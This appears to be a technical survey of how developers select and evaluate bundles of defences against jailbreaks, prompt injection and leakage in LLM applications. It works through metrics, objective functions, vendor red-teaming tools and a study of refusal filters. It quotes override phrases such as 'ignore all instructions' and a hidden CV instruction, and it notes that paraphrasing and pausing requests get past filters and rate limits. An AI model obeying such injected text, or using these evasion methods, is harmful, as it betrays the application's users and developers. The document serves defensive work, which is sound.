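# Automatic selection of defence bundles against attacks on language models

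## Attacks, defences and the measures used to compare them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build applications on these models, such as chatbots for customer service, assistants that search a company's files, and agents that send email or run code. Some people attack these applications by writing text that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend. A defence is any technique that prevents, detects or limits such attacks, and developers usually run several at once. A bundle is a set of defences used together, including their settings and order, and the target model is the language model they protect. A recommender is a program that proposes a bundle to meet a developer's stated objective, such as the most security or the shortest delay.

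Attackers exploit the way an application joins the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and often some documents into one stretch of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a developer can mark part of a query as data so that the engine never runs it as a command. He argues that because a language model only predicts the next token, the problem may never have a complete fix.

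### The attacks

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the limits on what a model will produce. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the user. For example, if a model has been trained not to swear, a user might ask it to play a foul-mouthed parrot. NIST's taxonomy lists such role-play as a manual technique, along with unusual encodings and demands that the model begin its reply by agreeing.

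In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to divert an application from its task by typing instructions that compete with the system prompt. For instance, the user might tell a translation app to ignore all instructions and output "I have been pwned". This example comes from *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a study built on an online game whose players try to coax a password out of a model. *Gandalf the Red* splits an attack into a payload, which is what the attacker wants the model to do, and a trigger, which helps persuade the model to do it (here the order to ignore all instructions).

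In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not need access to the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction.

Leakage attacks draw out text that the attacker should not see. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of risks maintained by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of a bank's chatbot that might repeat its system prompt to a curious customer, including the daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret and to keep passwords out of it. Other data can leak too. For example, an office assistant that can read everyone's calendar might tell an employee about a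 surprise party planned for her.

These categories overlap, and sources define them differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Pfister and colleagues call all of them prompt attacks. The distinctions matter because a defence may not work equally well against every category. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences only on direct jailbreaks, each in a single message, so their figures don't measure how well the same combinations would handle the recruiter's CV.

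The practical importance of each attack is also less settled than the rankings suggest. Prompt injection is first in OWASP's 2026 list, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (roughly, a model with more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs), according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the attacks were simply rare.

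### The path of a request

In another version of the recruiter example, the tool can also send email. The recruiter uploads a CV that contains the hidden line, and asks the tool to score the CV and invite the candidate if the score is high enough.

The application first applies ordinary software controls, checking the recruiter's login and counting requests against a quota. A rate limit like this cannot recognise an attack, but it hinders attackers because they usually need many attempts to refine their wording, and each attempt uses up part of the quota.

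An input guard then reads the text and either passes or blocks it. Some input guards compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of guards against jailbreaks, that this works only against attacks containing strings of unreadable characters. The hidden line in the CV is fluent English, so it would probably pass. Other input guards are guard models, separate classifiers or language models trained to tell harmful text from harmless. Luo and Han's tests included PromptGuard (86 million parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Any input guard will miss the hidden line if it receives only the recruiter's typed message and not the attached CV.

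Input modification changes the prompt instead of checking it for attacks. The application may add a safety reminder, append a string that researchers optimised to make the model more cautious, or wrap the CV in tags that mark it as data. David C lists such marking among the measures that make injection harder, and warns against any product whose seller claims to stop injection.

Defences inside the target model act either through safety training, long before the recruiter's request, or at inference, when they can inspect the model's internal gradients or steer its choice of tokens as it produces its reply. Because a developer who rents a model from a provider can rarely access its weights or retrain it, Luo and Han exclude both kinds from their experiments and test only defences that require neither.

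After the model replies, a second model may revise the reply (output refinement). An output guard reads the request and reply together and blocks the reply if it finds harm, in which case the user typically gets a stock refusal.

The last place on the path for a defence is the email tool, where fixed rules in ordinary code can decide whether to run a command in the model's output to send an invitation. David C relays a principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger wrote the CV, so the model that reads it may give the recruiter a score but may not send invitations. OWASP also wants authorisation checks outside the model, where they behave the same way every time. When OWASP (2026) announced its new list, the list's founder Steve Wilson urged developers to assume that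 models will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what they can access and do. In an agent, whatever a tool returns goes back into the model's context, and the path begins again with new untrusted text.

Researchers classify defences by where they act, but they use different categories, which makes their results harder to combine. Luo and Han use six stages (training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement, output guard), while Wang and colleagues use three (before, during and after the model's processing). Luo and Han class a safety instruction in the system prompt as an input modification, but Pfister and colleagues class it as an internal defence.

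### The measures, on an invented test

Suppose a developer sends 100 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests through an application, first without a bundle and then with one. Each attack has its own goal and gets one attempt. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded.

| | Without the bundle | With the bundle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeed, of 100 | 40 | 6 |
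| Legitimate requests that get no answer, of 1,000 | 5 | 35 |
| Replies that a judge prefers to a reference model's, of 500 | 250 | 230 |
| Mean response time | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |
| 95th-percentile response time | 3.5 s | 5.0 s |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves, here 40/100 or 40%. (Researchers count repeated attempts in several ways, and the figure can move a good deal with the counting.) The residual ASR is the rate that remains with the bundle in place, 6%. Subtracting gives the absolute risk reduction, 34 percentage points. The relative risk reduction divides that difference by the starting rate:

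$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{with}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}}=\frac{40-6}{40}=85\%$$

A bundle that took a sturdier model from 20% to 3% would also score 85%, with half the absolute gain.

An attack can fail because a guard blocks it or because the target model refuses it. Wang and colleagues therefore report the ASR alongside a pass guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that the guard lets through, whether or not the target model then refuses them. If the guards in the invented test passed 25 attacks and the target model refused 19 of them, the pass rate would be 25%, about four times the residual ASR, which would still be 6%.

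The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the bundle blocks or makes the model refuse. With the bundle, 35 requests go unanswered, but the target model had already refused 5 of those in the first run, so the bundle accounts for 30 and the rate is 3%. Pfister and colleagues count sessions rather than requests, and a session fails as soon as one request in it is blocked. If each request independently has a 3% chance of being blocked, a user who sends ten requests has only about a 74% chance ($0.97^{10}$) of finishing the session without a block.

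Answer quality is how good the replies to legitimate requests are, leaving out requests that the bundle blocks. In the table, a judge takes 500 requests that were answered both with and without the bundle and compares each reply with one from a fixed reference model. The application wins 50% of these comparisons without the bundle and 46% with it, a loss of 4 points, or 8% of the starting value. Luo and Han use AlpacaEval, which produces a similar win rate corrected for reply length, but they include ordinary requests that a guard blocks, so their score mixes quality with blocking. WildGuard, used as an input guard, lowered their score by 9.6% on average. A guard that only passes or blocks requests cannot make a reply worse, so presumably nearly all of that loss comes from false positives.

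Pfister and colleagues found that defences inside the model, such as a strict system prompt, can make replies worse without blocking any of them. Counting refusals does not detect this, and they suggest a drop in reply length as one alternative sign.

Added latency is the extra time a request takes because of the bundle. Wang and colleagues define it as the difference between average response times, which in the invented test is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish, rises by 1.5 seconds. The two increases can differ because a bundle may delay some requests much more than others. For example, a fast guard might add 0.1 seconds to every request, and a slow second model might add 3 seconds to the one request in ten that looks doubtful. The mean would rise by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 seconds, but most users would notice nothing while a tenth would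 wait 3.1 seconds longer.

### The size of the choice

With ten defences that a developer can only switch on or off, there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible bundles, counting the empty one. Running the invented test on every bundle takes 1,126,400 requests, or about 26 days at two seconds per request if run one at a time, which is tedious but feasible. If each defence has three possible thresholds, such as how suspicious a text must look before a guard blocks it, then each has four states, including off, and the number of bundles rises to $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576. Order multiplies the count again, since ten defences can be arranged in 3,628,800 sequences. Many of those sequences are impossible or redundant, because an output guard cannot run before there is an output, and two guards that only block produce the same combined result in either order. But order can change the result when one defence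 rewrites the prompt that the next one reads.

Real tests also take more requests than the invented one. For one family of attacks, Luo and Han allow 80 attempts at each of 100 goals, so testing one attack against one bundle on one target model can take up to 8,000 requests. They had 19 attacks and 15 defences, and they describe testing every attack against every defence as "prohibitively expensive", even without combining defences. Pfister and colleagues do search exhaustively for the best way to combine their defences, and say that this works when there are few enough defences.

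A developer can reduce the number of combinations to test by first testing each defence alone and keeping the best few. Luo and Han concede that this can miss good bundles, because two configurations that look mediocre alone may work better together than the top performers do. Two excellent guards may also catch the same attacks, in which case the second adds delay and false positives but very little protection.

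A recommender takes over this search or replaces it with a shortcut. Its inputs are a catalogue of defences with their possible settings, a description of the application (the target model, the tools, the points where untrusted text enters), the attacks that worry the developer, and an objective, perhaps with limits such as a false-positive rate below 2%. It also needs evidence of how the defences perform, from published measurements, experts' ratings or its own tests. It outputs one bundle or a short list of them, with settings and order, and often an expected figure for some of the measures above. The expected residual ASR is a measurement if somebody has already run that exact bundle on that exact application. Otherwise it is a prediction from other people's tests or from tests of the bundle's parts.

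## Stating what the bundle should optimise

A developer may ask for security, quality or latency (Luo and Han choose defences by security, utility or memory), but must also say how much the other measures may worsen. Otherwise, a request for the lowest added latency selects the empty bundle, which also leaves answer quality unchanged. Pfister and colleagues point out that blocking every input gives maximum security but makes the application unusable.

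A developer can add the measures up with weights, or set limits on some measures and optimise the one that remains. The developer can also ask for every bundle that is a sensible compromise and leave the choice to a person. These three rules can give different results for the same candidates, so the example below applies them to three invented bundles.

| Bundle | Attacks blocked | User sessions completed | Added latency |
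| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 97% | 90% | 2.0 s |
| B | 94% | 96% | 0.5 s |
| C | 85% | 99% | 0.05 s |

### Weighted sums and the developer utility

*Gandalf the Red* defines a weighted sum for this problem. Its threat model has a developer, attackers and legitimate users. Attackers and users both interact with the application in sessions of one or more requests, and can use each reply to write the next request. The developer tries to maximise a "developer utility".

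$$V=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R$$

where $Q$ is security, $R$ is usefulness to legitimate users, and the developer picks $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For $Q$, Pfister and colleagues propose the attacker failure rate, the share of attacker sessions in which every attempt fails. (The model assumes that an attacker keeps trying and stops at the first success.) For $R$ they propose the session completion rate, the share of user sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

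Modelling attackers and users separately keeps the result from depending on how many of each there are. If 1% of sessions are attacks, an application with no defences treats 99% of sessions correctly, while bundle A manages about 90%, so pooled accuracy would favour having no defences. Attackers also behave differently from users, because they treat a refusal as a hint and reword the attack, so the attacks an application receives depend on its defences. Session-level measures can also capture the effect of closing a session after, say, three blocked requests, which should hinder a persistent attacker much more than a user who triggers a filter once.

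The developer still has to decide whose sessions to count. Pfister and colleagues measured $R$ on 1,000 ordinary chat prompts and on 60 legitimate prompts they wrote to look suspicious, and for most defences the two results differed widely.

To apply $V$ to the invented bundles, suppose first that each attacker gets one attempt, so $Q$ is the share of attacks blocked. Moving from A to B lowers $Q$ by 3 points and raises $R$ by 6, so the two bundles tie when $3(1-\lambda)=6\lambda$, or $\lambda=1/3$. Moving from B to C lowers $Q$ by 9 points and raises $R$ by 3, so they tie at $\lambda=3/4$. A therefore has the highest $V$ when $\lambda$ is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and C when it is above 3/4.

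Few people can say whether their $\lambda$ is 0.3 or 0.7, but they may be able to estimate costs. Suppose an application gets 10 attacker sessions and 1,000 user sessions a day, a successful attack costs $500 and an interrupted user session costs $2. If every attack succeeded and every user session were interrupted, attacks would cost $5,000 a day and interruptions $2,000. Minimising the expected daily cost is therefore the same as maximising $V$ with $\lambda=2000/7000\approx 0.29$, which selects A. If a successful attack costs only $100, $\lambda$ is 0.67 and B is selected, and at $50 it is 0.8 and C is selected.

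The number of attempts matters as well. If each attacker gets ten independent attempts, the attacker failure rates fall to about 74%, 54% and 20%, and A now wins up to $\lambda\approx 0.77$ instead of 1/3. (Real attackers learn from their failures, so independence probably flatters all three bundles.)

$V$ has no term for latency, so A would score the same if it added 20 seconds instead of 2. Pfister and colleagues mention the cost of running the application as a possible extension.

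### How rescaling can change the winner

Adding latency to the sum requires converting seconds to a scale comparable with percentages. (Pfister and colleagues assume that $Q$ and $R$ are already in comparable units.) One popular method assigns 0 to the fastest candidate, 1 to the slowest, and proportional values to the others. If $L$ is this scaled latency and the score is $0.5Q+0.2R-0.3L$, C scores highest among A, B and C.

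Now add a fourth bundle, D, which blocks 98% of attacks, completes 90% of sessions and adds 10 seconds.

| Bundle | $L$ without D | Score without D | $L$ with D | Score with D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.000 | 0.365 | 0.196 | 0.606 |
| B | 0.231 | 0.593 | 0.045 | **0.648** |
| C | 0.000 | **0.623** | 0.000 | 0.623 |
| D | – | – | 1.000 | 0.370 |

Adding D changes the recommendation from C to B, even though D ranks last and B and C are unchanged. Without D, one extra second counts as much as 31 percentage points of blocked attacks, and with D it counts as much as 6. Discarding the bundles that another candidate beats outright would not help, because D blocks the most attacks and so would not be discarded.

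Decision analysts call this rank reversal. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, uses a worked problem about choosing a supplier to trace such reversals to the rescaling step. It is less clear how often they matter in practice. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, audited 27 combinations of ranking method and dataset from the published literature. The top choice stayed the same in 96.3% of them when the losing options were made slightly worse. But each change was small (for most options, no bigger than the gap to the next one down), so this result provides little evidence about the effect of adding an option five times slower than any other on the list. In a stricter test, which splits the problem into pairwise comparisons and rebuilds the ranking from them, 48.1% of the combinations failed.

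With another formula, a different kind of new candidate may cause the same problem. The simple additive method in *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) divides the lowest latency by each candidate's latency, so the fastest scores 1. Adding a slower candidate doesn't change the existing scores, but adding a new fastest one lowers every other candidate's latency score. Suppose the developer rescales latency in this way, keeps the same weights, and adds a keyword filter as a fourth candidate alongside A, B and C. The filter takes 5 milliseconds, blocks 20% of attacks and completes 99% of sessions. It ranks last, but adding it changes the winner from C to A.

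The developer can avoid this by setting the scale before looking at the candidates, for example by letting 0 seconds count as 0 and 5 seconds as 1. B then wins with or without D. If 2 seconds counts as 1 instead, C wins, again regardless of D. The scale still decides the result, but the developer has chosen it knowingly, and a new entry in the catalogue can't change it. For the same reason, published weights mean little without the scale. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) gives latency a hand-picked weight of 0.1 and describes the terms as "normalized" without saying how, so a reader cannot work out how much each second counts.

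### Limits on some measures

Under the second rule, the developer optimises one measure and requires the others to stay within limits. For example, a developer who wants to block as many attacks as possible, while completing at least 95% of sessions and adding at most 1 second, would select B. A breaks both limits, and C meets them but blocks fewer attacks than B.

A developer who sets limits can select bundles that no choice of weights would select. Consider a bundle that blocks 90% of attacks and completes 97% of sessions. It is between B and C on both measures, but a little below the straight line that joins them on a graph, so either B or C scores higher under $V$ at every value of $\lambda$. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes this as a serious drawback of weighted sums. A developer who needs 97% of sessions completed would want this bundle, since the alternative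 is C, which blocks 5 percentage points fewer attacks.

Limits do not have this problem. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) includes the theorem that every efficient solution (one that no other beats on some measure without losing on another) is optimal under some set of limits. If the limits are set at an efficient bundle's own figures, any bundle that met them and did better on the remaining measure would beat it outright, so no such bundle can exist. However, a bundle that is optimal under the limits may not be efficient, because if two bundles tie on the optimised measure, the rule may return the one that is worse on the rest. A developer should therefore add a tie-break.

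Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, optimise a single guard model, a general-purpose language model whose system prompt specifies what to block. They look for the prompt with which the guard passes the most benign requests while missing at most a share $\alpha$ of attacks. They require an upper confidence bound on the miss rate to fall below $\alpha$ as well, because the measured rate on a finite test could be below $\alpha$ by chance.

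A bundle can miss fewer attacks than the limit allows and still be rejected. Suppose bundle B missed 6 of 100 attacks, and the limit is 10%. A bundle with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would miss six or fewer in about 12% of such tests, so a developer who accepts only a 10% chance of wrongly passing such a bundle must reject B. Testing several candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so one of the paper's two procedures divides the accepted chance by the number of candidates. With three candidates, the threshold is 3.3%, and A passes because it missed 3 attacks, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8%. With 20 candidates, the number of prompts that Jawad and colleagues generated for this procedure, the threshold is 0.5% and A fails.

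In four of their twelve prompt-injection settings, no prompt from the fixed pool qualified, so the procedure returned nothing. Their other procedure, which rewrites prompts in response to the results, found a qualifying prompt in all twelve. With GPT-4o-mini as the guard on a set of indirect injections, this second procedure's prompts passed 58% of benign requests when the permitted risk $\alpha$ was 10%, and 86% when it was 20% or 30%. The guarantee assumes that future attacks resemble the test attacks, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

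### Leaving the choice to a person

A recommender can also show the Pareto front instead of choosing one bundle. A, B, C and D are all on it. A bundle that blocked 93% of attacks, completed 95% of sessions and added 0.6 seconds would not be, because B beats it on all three measures. The developer can then see the trade-offs between bundles. For example, going from B to A stops 3 more attacks in every 100, but interrupts 6 more user sessions in every 100 and adds 1.5 seconds.

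With a Pareto front, nobody has to choose weights before seeing which bundles are available. If the recommender already has figures for every candidate, it can find the front by comparing them. If it has to search, finding the front takes more computation, because one set of weights or limits produces only one solution, as *Multi-Objective Yield Optimization for Electrical Machines using Machine Learning* (2022) notes, and the search has to run again with different values to find others.

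Fronts also grow as measures are added. The 93% bundle would return to the list if memory were also measured and the bundle used less of it than B. Someone also has to choose again whenever the catalogue changes, perhaps with a different result, which is awkward for a tool meant to be automatic.

### Severity, uneven false alarms and slow outliers

All three rules use only the measures they are given, which are averages. Pfister and colleagues treat all successful attacks as equally severe, but suggest that in practice one might weight them by severity and likelihood. Suppose 10 of 100 test attacks try to make an agent send out company files, and the other 90 try to make it swear. If all six attacks that get past B send out files, and all 15 that get past C produce swearing, most developers would want C, despite its lower score.

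False alarms can also fall mostly on a small group of users. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 (35.71%) legitimate legal and compliance questions containing alarming keywords, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. If such questions made up 2% of an application's traffic, these errors would add only 0.7 points to its overall false-positive rate, but lawyers would find the application close to useless. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their overall pass rate may hide unequal error rates across user groups, which they did not study. A developer who knows which groups matter can set a separate false-positive limit for each.

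Average latency, which Abdulkadir uses to score configurations, hides slow outliers in the same way, and even a 95th percentile can miss them. If one request in 25 waited 12.5 extra seconds and the rest had no extra delay, B would still average 0.5 extra seconds, and the 95th percentile of the extra delay would be zero. A limit such as "at most 1% of requests may wait more than 3 extra seconds" would catch these outliers.

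### When to prefer a limit to a weight

In a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another, and Edalatpanah warns that strong results may in this way conceal a severe shortfall. $V$ has this problem at its extremes. A bundle that blocks everything has $Q=1$ and $R=0$, and it beats A, B and C whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.03. (Multiplying the measures instead of adding them avoids this particular result, since a zero on any measure that counts makes the whole product zero.)

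A hard limit on a measure is safer when no gain elsewhere could make up for failing it. If the agent can pay invoices, a bundle that lets through 15% of attacks may be unacceptable however fast it is. Hard limits also suit constraints set from outside, such as a phone system that hangs up after three seconds of silence. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) similarly advises choosing defences by the operational constraint that matters most. It recommends simple rule-based filters where speed and throughput are the priority, and reserves prompt-perturbation methods for applications that can tolerate the delay.

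Weights avoid the sharp cutoff that a limit creates. A requirement to block at least 95% of attacks rejects B, which blocks 94%, and leaves A, which interrupts 6 more sessions in every 100 and takes four times as long. On a test of 100 attacks, B missed the limit by a single attack, which could easily be chance. Doing better than a limit requires also doesn't count in a bundle's favour. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* describes a compromise in which breaking a limit multiplies the weighted sum by a factor between 0 and 1, so the penalty can grow with the size of the miss.

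A weighted sum also always selects a bundle, which is convenient, but it gives the developer no warning when all the candidates are bad. Abdulkadir, whose own study used a weighted sum, expects real deployments to keep the measures separate or use constraints. Based on the examples above, I would set limits for the few intolerable outcomes and use weights for the rest. With $\lambda=0.8$, for instance, C has the highest $V$ of the three, but if the developer first requires a bundle to block at least 90% of attacks, C is excluded and B is selected.

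## Recommending defences from a list of threats or findings

The simplest recommenders start from a list of threats, or of attacks that have already worked on the application, look up a defence for each entry, and propose all of those defences as a bundle. They do not optimise any of the objectives above or run the bundle before recommending it. A lookup takes almost no computation, while one run of the invented test takes 1,100 requests, but the recommendation can only be as good as the table that links threats to defences.

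### From a failed test to a setting

The list often comes from red-teaming, in which the developer or a hired company attacks the application to find its weaknesses. *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment*, January 2026 documentation from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes a product that turns the results into recommendations.

Suppose the developer of the recruiter's tool runs such a test, and a hidden line in a CV gets the tool to email an invitation. Palo Alto Networks' product first records the attack prompt, the model's responses, and the attack's severity and success rate. It also files the attack under a category (security, safety, brand reputation or compliance) and a sub-category, which here would be indirect prompt injection.

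The recommender then looks up a control for the category. Palo Alto Networks gives the examples of prompt injection protection for security vulnerabilities and toxic content moderation for safety concerns. Finally, the control needs settings. For the recruiter's tool, the right ones might be to block suspicious text instead of just logging it, and to check attached files as well as typed messages.

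A lookup by category ignores details of the attack, such as that the line arrived in an attachment or that the harmful action was sending an email, so it might return a detector that reads only typed messages. If the table lists only detectors, the lookup also can't return a fixed rule on the email tool, which would work however the candidate worded the line.

The recommender also has no basis for recommending defences against attacks that nobody tried. In an example list of attack categories from Palo Alto Networks, indirect prompt injection is available but not selected by default. A developer who kept that default would get no finding about the CV and therefore no recommendation, just as if the application had resisted the attack.

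### What two commercial products take in and return

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* explains how the company scores the findings. The product sends each attack prompt several times, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. It counts a prompt as one success even if the prompt works more than once. The report gives the attack success rate and a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the number and severity of successful attacks. A developer who disagrees with a verdict can correct it and recalculate the scores.

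The recommendations have two parts. The first is a set of guardrail settings for the risk categories in which attacks succeeded. The developer has to create a security profile with these settings and attach it by hand. The second is a list of further measures, which Palo Alto Networks says it ranks by "effectiveness and implementation feasibility". The documentation doesn't explain how the company estimates either, and it gives no expected residual ASR, false-positive rate or latency for the recommended settings. The company claims that the recommendations protect better than generic best practices, but the documentation contains no measurements to support this.

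Enkrypt AI, another vendor, offers a similar service. According to its *Generate a guardrail and policy for risk mitigation based on summary*, a developer's software sends a summary of red-team results and receives a written analysis, a set of detector settings and a short status message. The summary contains success percentages and test counts by type of harm and attack method, but no transcripts and no description of the application or its users. The settings can switch on any of eleven detectors, such as those for injection attacks, toxicity and banned keywords, but include no thresholds.

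In Enkrypt AI's example response, the analysis reports that attacks succeeded 98% of the time for chemistry and 92% for biology. The policy switches on a single detector, which enforces ten written rules. The first rule forbids prompts that refer to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or processes, unless a trusted source has verified them as safe and educational. On a website that tutors chemistry students, this could block a large share of legitimate questions, and nothing in the summary would reveal that the application teaches chemistry. The response has no field for expected benefit, false positives or delay. (The description also promises a system prompt, but the response format doesn't include one.)

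The example request also shows how little evidence a finding can rest on. Its risk score of 19.35 is the pooled success rate, 6 successes in 31 tests, so a biased answer counts as much as instructions for a chemical weapon. Only three of the tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and none succeeded. If half of such attacks worked on a model, all three would still fail about one time in eight.

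Neither product's documentation mentions asking the developer for an objective. A developer who needs the shortest delay and one who needs the most security could send Enkrypt AI identical summaries, and it would have no basis for giving them different policies.

### Testing one defence at a time

A developer can test a row of the table by running the same attacks with and without the defence, changing nothing else. Promptfoo, another red-teaming tool, makes this easier by listing the successful attacks next to each proposed fix, so the developer can repeat them after applying the fix. If the attacks then fail, the defence presumably stopped them.

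*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) applied this idea to a small set of defences. The study used 17 probes (attack templates) covering five of OWASP's categories, and fixed both the probes and the expected results in advance. A scanner sent each probe to several addresses on the target, so one probe could produce more than one finding.

The four targets were small programs that imitate an LLM application without containing a language model. The first had no defences. The second had only a refusal filter, which returned a stock refusal if a prompt matched any of eight text patterns, such as "ignore previous". The third had only budget controls, which capped reply length, permitted only one model, and limited each network address to five requests per second. The fourth had all of these defences, plus a login requirement for the list of tools and a scrubber that removed credentials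 and personal data.

| Findings (number of probes) | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak (6) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (3) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (3) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

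Maiorano credits the refusal filter with stopping jailbreaks and system prompt leakage, and the budget controls with stopping disclosure and unbounded consumption (requests that run up costs). Only the target with all the defences stopped excessive agency. The probes for that category mostly checked whether someone could see the application's tools without logging in, so the login requirement alone would probably have stopped them, but no target had it without the other defences.

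In the totals of 40, 25, 6 and 0, the fall from 25 to 6 doesn't measure the effect of adding a defence, because the target with budget controls didn't have the refusal filter. Most of that fall was also accidental. Budget controls don't filter prompts by content, but the jailbreak findings dropped from 12 to 0 because the scanner sent all its probes from one address in quick succession, and the target rejected further requests once the rate exceeded five per second. Some of the rejected requests were jailbreaks that would have worked. The disclosure probes needed several requests in a row, and the rate limit cut them off before the leak.

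Maiorano had expected jailbreaks, disclosure and system prompt leakage to get past the budget controls, and explains why they didn't. If those attacks had succeeded as often as they did with no defences, the target would have had 30 findings instead of 6, more than the 25 with the refusal filter. The target with all the defences had the same rate limit, so its having no disclosure findings isn't evidence that the scrubber works either.

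A developer who took the table at face value might install a rate limit to stop leaks, but an attacker could get around it by pausing between requests. Maiorano also warns that a developer who later removes the limit, for example to serve heavy users, could bring back a leak that nobody knew about.

In a related test in the same study, the two targets with rate limits appeared to block at least 98% of attacks when the scanner sent its requests at full speed. When it paused for 300 milliseconds between requests, the target with budget controls blocked none and the one with all the defences blocked 10%. A tester can avoid this problem by pacing the requests and counting any attack interrupted by the rate limit as untested. Palo Alto Networks excludes attacks that end in errors from its success rate, which should help if its product counts rate-limit rejections as errors.

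### Rewording the attacks

Maiorano's refusal filter removed every jailbreak finding, but the filter's patterns and the probes were based on the same well-known tricks, such as asking the model to play "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). To see how much this result depended on wording, Maiorano ran the paced test above on a larger set of 60 attack templates. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each template, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words.

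| Blocked by the refusal filter | Original wording | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

Paraphrasing lowered the block rates by 15 and 25 percentage points. But the original rates matter more for a recommender, because a filter that looked perfect against six jailbreak probes blocked only a fifth of a broader set before paraphrasing. The counts are small, and the 25-point drop comes from two blocked prompts out of eight. The paraphrases were also bound to be hard for a filter that looks for fixed phrases, because Gemini had instructions to avoid them. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the intent.

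The paper also concludes that budget controls resist paraphrasing because their block rate didn't fall, but that rate was already 0% with the original wording. A cap on reply length works the same way however an attacker phrases the request, though this test provides no evidence for that.

Programs that only imitate an LLM application make it easy to isolate a defence, but a real model might refuse some attacks by itself or leak information in ways that the imitation doesn't. Maiorano therefore put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences, and found the same block rates as for the refusal filter alone. Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable on these attacks. However, Maiorano counted a reply as blocked only if it contained the filter's stock phrase or if the target rejected the request outright. If Gemini refused in its own words, the attack would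 have counted as unblocked, so the result is weak evidence about the model.

Maiorano didn't measure how many legitimate requests the defences block. The reported precision of 1.00 is for the scanner, which produced no findings in the five categories where the study had predicted none. The scanner's older checks for ordinary web attacks did worse, still producing 37 findings on the target with all the defences, mostly because they misclassified its refusal message as a successful injection. A recommender that received those findings would propose defences against attacks that had failed.

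### Language models as selectors

A language model, rather than a fixed table, could choose the defences and take into account details that a category leaves out. (Enkrypt AI's documentation doesn't say what writes its policies, but the free-form analysis suggests a language model.) *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) tested how well four models select security controls under a budget. It covers general cybersecurity, with threats such as ransomware and controls such as multi-factor login, so it is only indirect evidence about defences for LLM applications.

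They describe each threat as an attack graph, in which the nodes are positions that an attacker can reach and the edges are the steps between them. Each control reduces the chance that certain steps succeed. The risk of a selection $s$ is the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining path:

$$R(s)=\max_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{\text{steps}} p_{\text{step}}(s)$$

For example, suppose an attacker can reach a database directly or through an employee's workstation, every step succeeds unless a control hinders it, and the budget covers two controls. Two strong controls on the direct route might cut the chance of success there to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but the attacker would then use the workstation and $R$ would still be 1. One strong control on the direct route (0.1) and a mediocre one on the workstation route (0.4) reduce $R$ to 0.4. A developer who puts two excellent detectors on typed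 messages and none on attachments likewise leaves one route undefended.

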